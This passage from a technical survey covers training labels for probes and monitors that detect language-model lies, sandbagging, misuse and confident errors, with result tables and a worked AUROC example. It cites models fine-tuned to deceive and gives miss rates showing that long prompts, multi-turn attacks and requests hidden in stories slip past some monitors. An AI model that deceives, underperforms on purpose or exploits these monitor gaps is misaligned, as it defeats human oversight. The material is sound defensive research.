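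In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a probe of this kind on models they had fine-tuned to lie. One model used feminine grammar when writing on the user's behalf but denied knowing the user's gender. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on the trained lies. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest replies to some extent. But the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary replies, and that threshold no longer separated the two well.

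A developer can also ask another model to judge whether a reply is deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared a judge's labels with labels based on the prompt's instructions, using Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged the replies to the second kind for spontaneous deception. Probes trained on the judge's labels scored 0.981 on spontaneous deception and 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on the instruction labels scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Instruction labels were much worse for telling types of deception apart. A classifier trained on them recognised 99.5% of honest replies in the spontaneous setting but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

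One label for deception, whether the model contradicts itself, is nearly an internal target. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models a neutral question, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. But answers sometimes changed at random, and a review by GPT-5 changed about 25% of the labels. The researchers then fine-tuned whole models on the reviewed labels, a more flexible method than a probe. The detectors scored 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on and 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

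### Labels for high-stakes conversations and misuse

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues built a monitor for conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10. They dropped examples with middling ratings or low confidence. The label is therefore based on GPT-4o's rating, used as a proxy for potential harm.

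On six other datasets, mostly of text written by people, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. However, GPT-4o also labelled these datasets, and the researchers again removed the ambiguous cases, so the score partly measures how well the probes reproduce GPT-4o's labels on clear cases. People who checked some of those labels largely agreed with them. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor.

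Kramár and colleagues labeled the data for Gemini's cyberattack monitors in three ways. They had security experts label short attack requests and harmless questions that resemble them. The researchers generated longer conversations to be either harmful or harmless, and counted all ordinary user traffic as harmless. These labels stand in for the user's intention, which the text may not reveal, since a defender and an attacker can ask the same question. Counting all traffic as harmless also mislabels any real attacks in it, which matters little if attacks are rare.

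The table gives error rates for two probes and a prompted language model. Both probes learned from the same examples, none of which had long prompts.

| Test | Linear probe | Probe selected by the researchers | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed: short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks missed: several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks missed: long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
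| Attacks missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks missed: requests hidden in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short attack request barely changes the average in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens. The selected probe instead uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens. A similar probe without this feature missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. Poor transfer can therefore come from how the probe combines token scores rather than from a bad label, and a developer should check this before collecting new labels.

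### Nine rules and their limits

The table lists nine rules for choosing and checking a label. A basis of "experiments" means researchers have measured the failure the rule addresses or the benefit of following it. "Argument" means the rule is based on reasoning and has had little direct testing.

| Rule | When it lapses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the failure to be caught | The monitor only selects cases for a broader check | Experiments on deception |
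| List every label that agrees with the chosen one in training | The labels will also agree wherever the monitor is used | Argument, with measured examples |
| Add cases where those labels disagree | The model has no information that separates them | Experiments |
| Balance out cues in the question and answer | The cue will remain reliable on new data | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Use an internal target where unlabelled data are plentiful and confident errors are rare | Confident errors become common, as they may after more training or with new questions | Mostly argument |
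| Keep some ground truth to set thresholds and measure confident errors | Reviewers check a fixed number of top-scoring cases, which removes the need for a threshold but not for the measurement | Experiments for thresholds, argument for confident errors |
| Compare the monitor with an untrained confidence score | Answers are long, or the failure isn't a factual error | Experiments |
| Test on several degrees of shift | The developer can label a representative sample of real use | Experiments |
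| Combine signals that fail differently | Both signals miss the same cases | Experiments |

#### Choosing the label

A monitor for lies needs a different label from a monitor for honest mistakes, and even "lies" may be too broad. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and tested them on generated examples of each type. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the three best probes for only 8. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a detector that responds to general misbehaviour may still help investigators in an audit, even if it can't identify lies.

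A method's name doesn't reliably indicate its training label. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for error detectors, includes a "semantic entropy probe" that it trains on answers labeled correct or hallucinated. This is a correctness probe, so its results aren't evidence about training on entropy.

A developer should list rival labels because training can't separate two labels that agree on every example. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that read text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) for signs of deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when all the text came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

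In Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), *False Sense of Security*, the rival label was the dataset each prompt came from. The researchers trained probes to separate prompts in malicious datasets from prompts in harmless ones, and the probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But one of these probes flagged 10% of the prompts in a new harmless dataset and none in a new malicious one.

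To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content and kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the prompts as harmless. A developer can run this test with little effort on any monitor whose training classes come from different datasets.

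#### Changing the training data

Once a developer has found a rival label, adding training examples where it conflicts with the intended label can stop the probe from relying on it, as in von Klinski and colleagues' study. However, the probe still can't use information that the hidden state doesn't contain.

Balancing helps with simpler cues, but is hard to do completely. McKenzie and colleagues removed training examples that a word-counting classifier could label from a few words, such as "minor". Their probe still rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and changed its rating when they deleted the word "emergency". Bhandari and colleagues provide better evidence for the rule, since their balanced label improved transfer in five of six tests. Balancing out a cue that will remain reliable is a mistake, because the probe would lose useful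 information.

The case for internal targets is strongest when the developer has many unlabelled questions like the ones users will ask, because semantic entropy can label all of them. The 2024 experiment didn't test this advantage, since its training sets were the same size.

The other condition is that confident errors are rare, and a developer can't assume this from a model's size or quality. *HACK* (2025) found that several models, including larger and instruction-tuned ones, made errors with high certainty even though separate checks suggested that they had the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that the same confident errors recur across different settings, so rewording the prompt may not reveal them.

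#### Checking the monitor

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a monitor with a good AUROC can still have a badly set threshold. Cooney and colleagues found such a mistake in the code released with the 2025 deception probe. The monitor scored each reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, which vary more than averages do. In the published results, the probe caught 96% of lies on a role-playing test, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary replies. With the threshold set from whole-reply scores, it caught 73%.

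The graded examples need checking too. In one public test of lie detectors, an automated reviewer disagreed with 13% of the labels for honest answers and 34% of those for lies. Many of the disputed labels probably came from mistakes in the underlying answer key.

Confident errors are rarer than ordinary ones, so they are harder to collect. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a probe may need few examples of the failure if it has many examples of normal behaviour. The evidence includes spam detection, which is an easy task for a language model, so the result may not extend to confident errors.

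Comparing a trained monitor with an untrained score shows whether training was worth the effort. On short answers, whole-answer probability beat nearly all of Stacey and colleagues' trained probes on unfamiliar data. Misuse and deception monitors have no such score, but other comparisons are easy to make. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases had 84% to 100% accuracy on Wang and colleagues' familiar data, close to the probes' accuracy. Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B whether a transcript contained a lie, which gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99.

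A developer can start testing for shift before seeing any real traffic. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had language models write several kinds of conversation for each of three monitors, then trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others. The table gives the median AUROCs for this test and the same test on real samples.

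| Monitor | New kinds, generated conversations | New kinds, real samples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The generated conversations ranked the monitors correctly but made transfer look better than it was. They also helped show which monitors need more labelled data. Reducing the training set from 590 to 80 conversations lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths for the first two monitors, but by up to 0.21 for the instruction monitor. That monitor needed examples of every kind, whereas one kind was nearly enough for the high-stakes monitor. Even a few real samples are valuable. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, improved their probes by adding 32 labelled conversations from the target dataset.

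Work on both error monitors and misuse monitors supports the last rule. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* combined entropy with a correctness probe. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. This arrangement can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because those prompts never reach the second monitor.

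### A worked example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a monitor marks each answer as certain or uncertain:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong | 100 | 200 |

If the system withholds the uncertain answers, it catches 200 of the 300 errors. To find the AUROC, we compare each of the 300 wrong answers with each of the 700 right ones, which gives 210,000 pairs. The wrong answer is uncertain and the right one certain in 120,000 pairs. Another 80,000 pairs are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore 160,000/210,000, or 0.76.

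The system passes 700 answers, of which 100 (14%) are wrong. If the developer's target is 5%, changing the threshold won't help, because all 700 have the same score. A better probe for the same uncertainty label wouldn't help either. The developer needs a second probe that can separate right answers from wrong ones when the model is certain, and its training labels have to come from a source other than the model's uncertainty.

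A 5% error rate allows one wrong answer for every 19 right ones. If the second probe withholds none of the 600 right answers, the system can pass at most 31 wrong ones, so the probe has to catch 69 of the 100 confident errors. In practice it will also withhold some right answers. If it catches c wrong answers and withholds w right ones, the target requires

(100 − c) / (100 − c + 600 − w) ≤ 0.05

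which gives c ≥ 68.4 + w/19. Every 19 right answers that the probe withholds therefore require it to catch one more error.

On self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of up to 0.86 on familiar datasets and 0.69 to 0.79 on others. The table shows what a correctness probe with these AUROCs might achieve here, assuming that its scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread.

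| Second probe's AUROC on certain answers | Errors caught, of 100 | Right answers withheld, of 600 | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 75 | 118 | 507 |
| 0.79 | 81 | 238 | 381 |
| 0.69 | 94 | 482 | 124 |

All three probes meet the target, but they differ widely in how many of the model's answers users still see. Users see about half with the best probe but only one in eight with the worst, because the system then withholds most of the right answers too. The second probe could also release some of the 100 right answers marked uncertain, but any wrong answers released with them would count towards the 5%.

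The developer needs graded answers from the new data to choose the second probe's threshold and to confirm that the system meets the target. If 59 randomly chosen passed answers contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. A system with an error rate just under 5% would fail this check about 19 times in 20, so the developer would need either a much larger sample or a stricter threshold.
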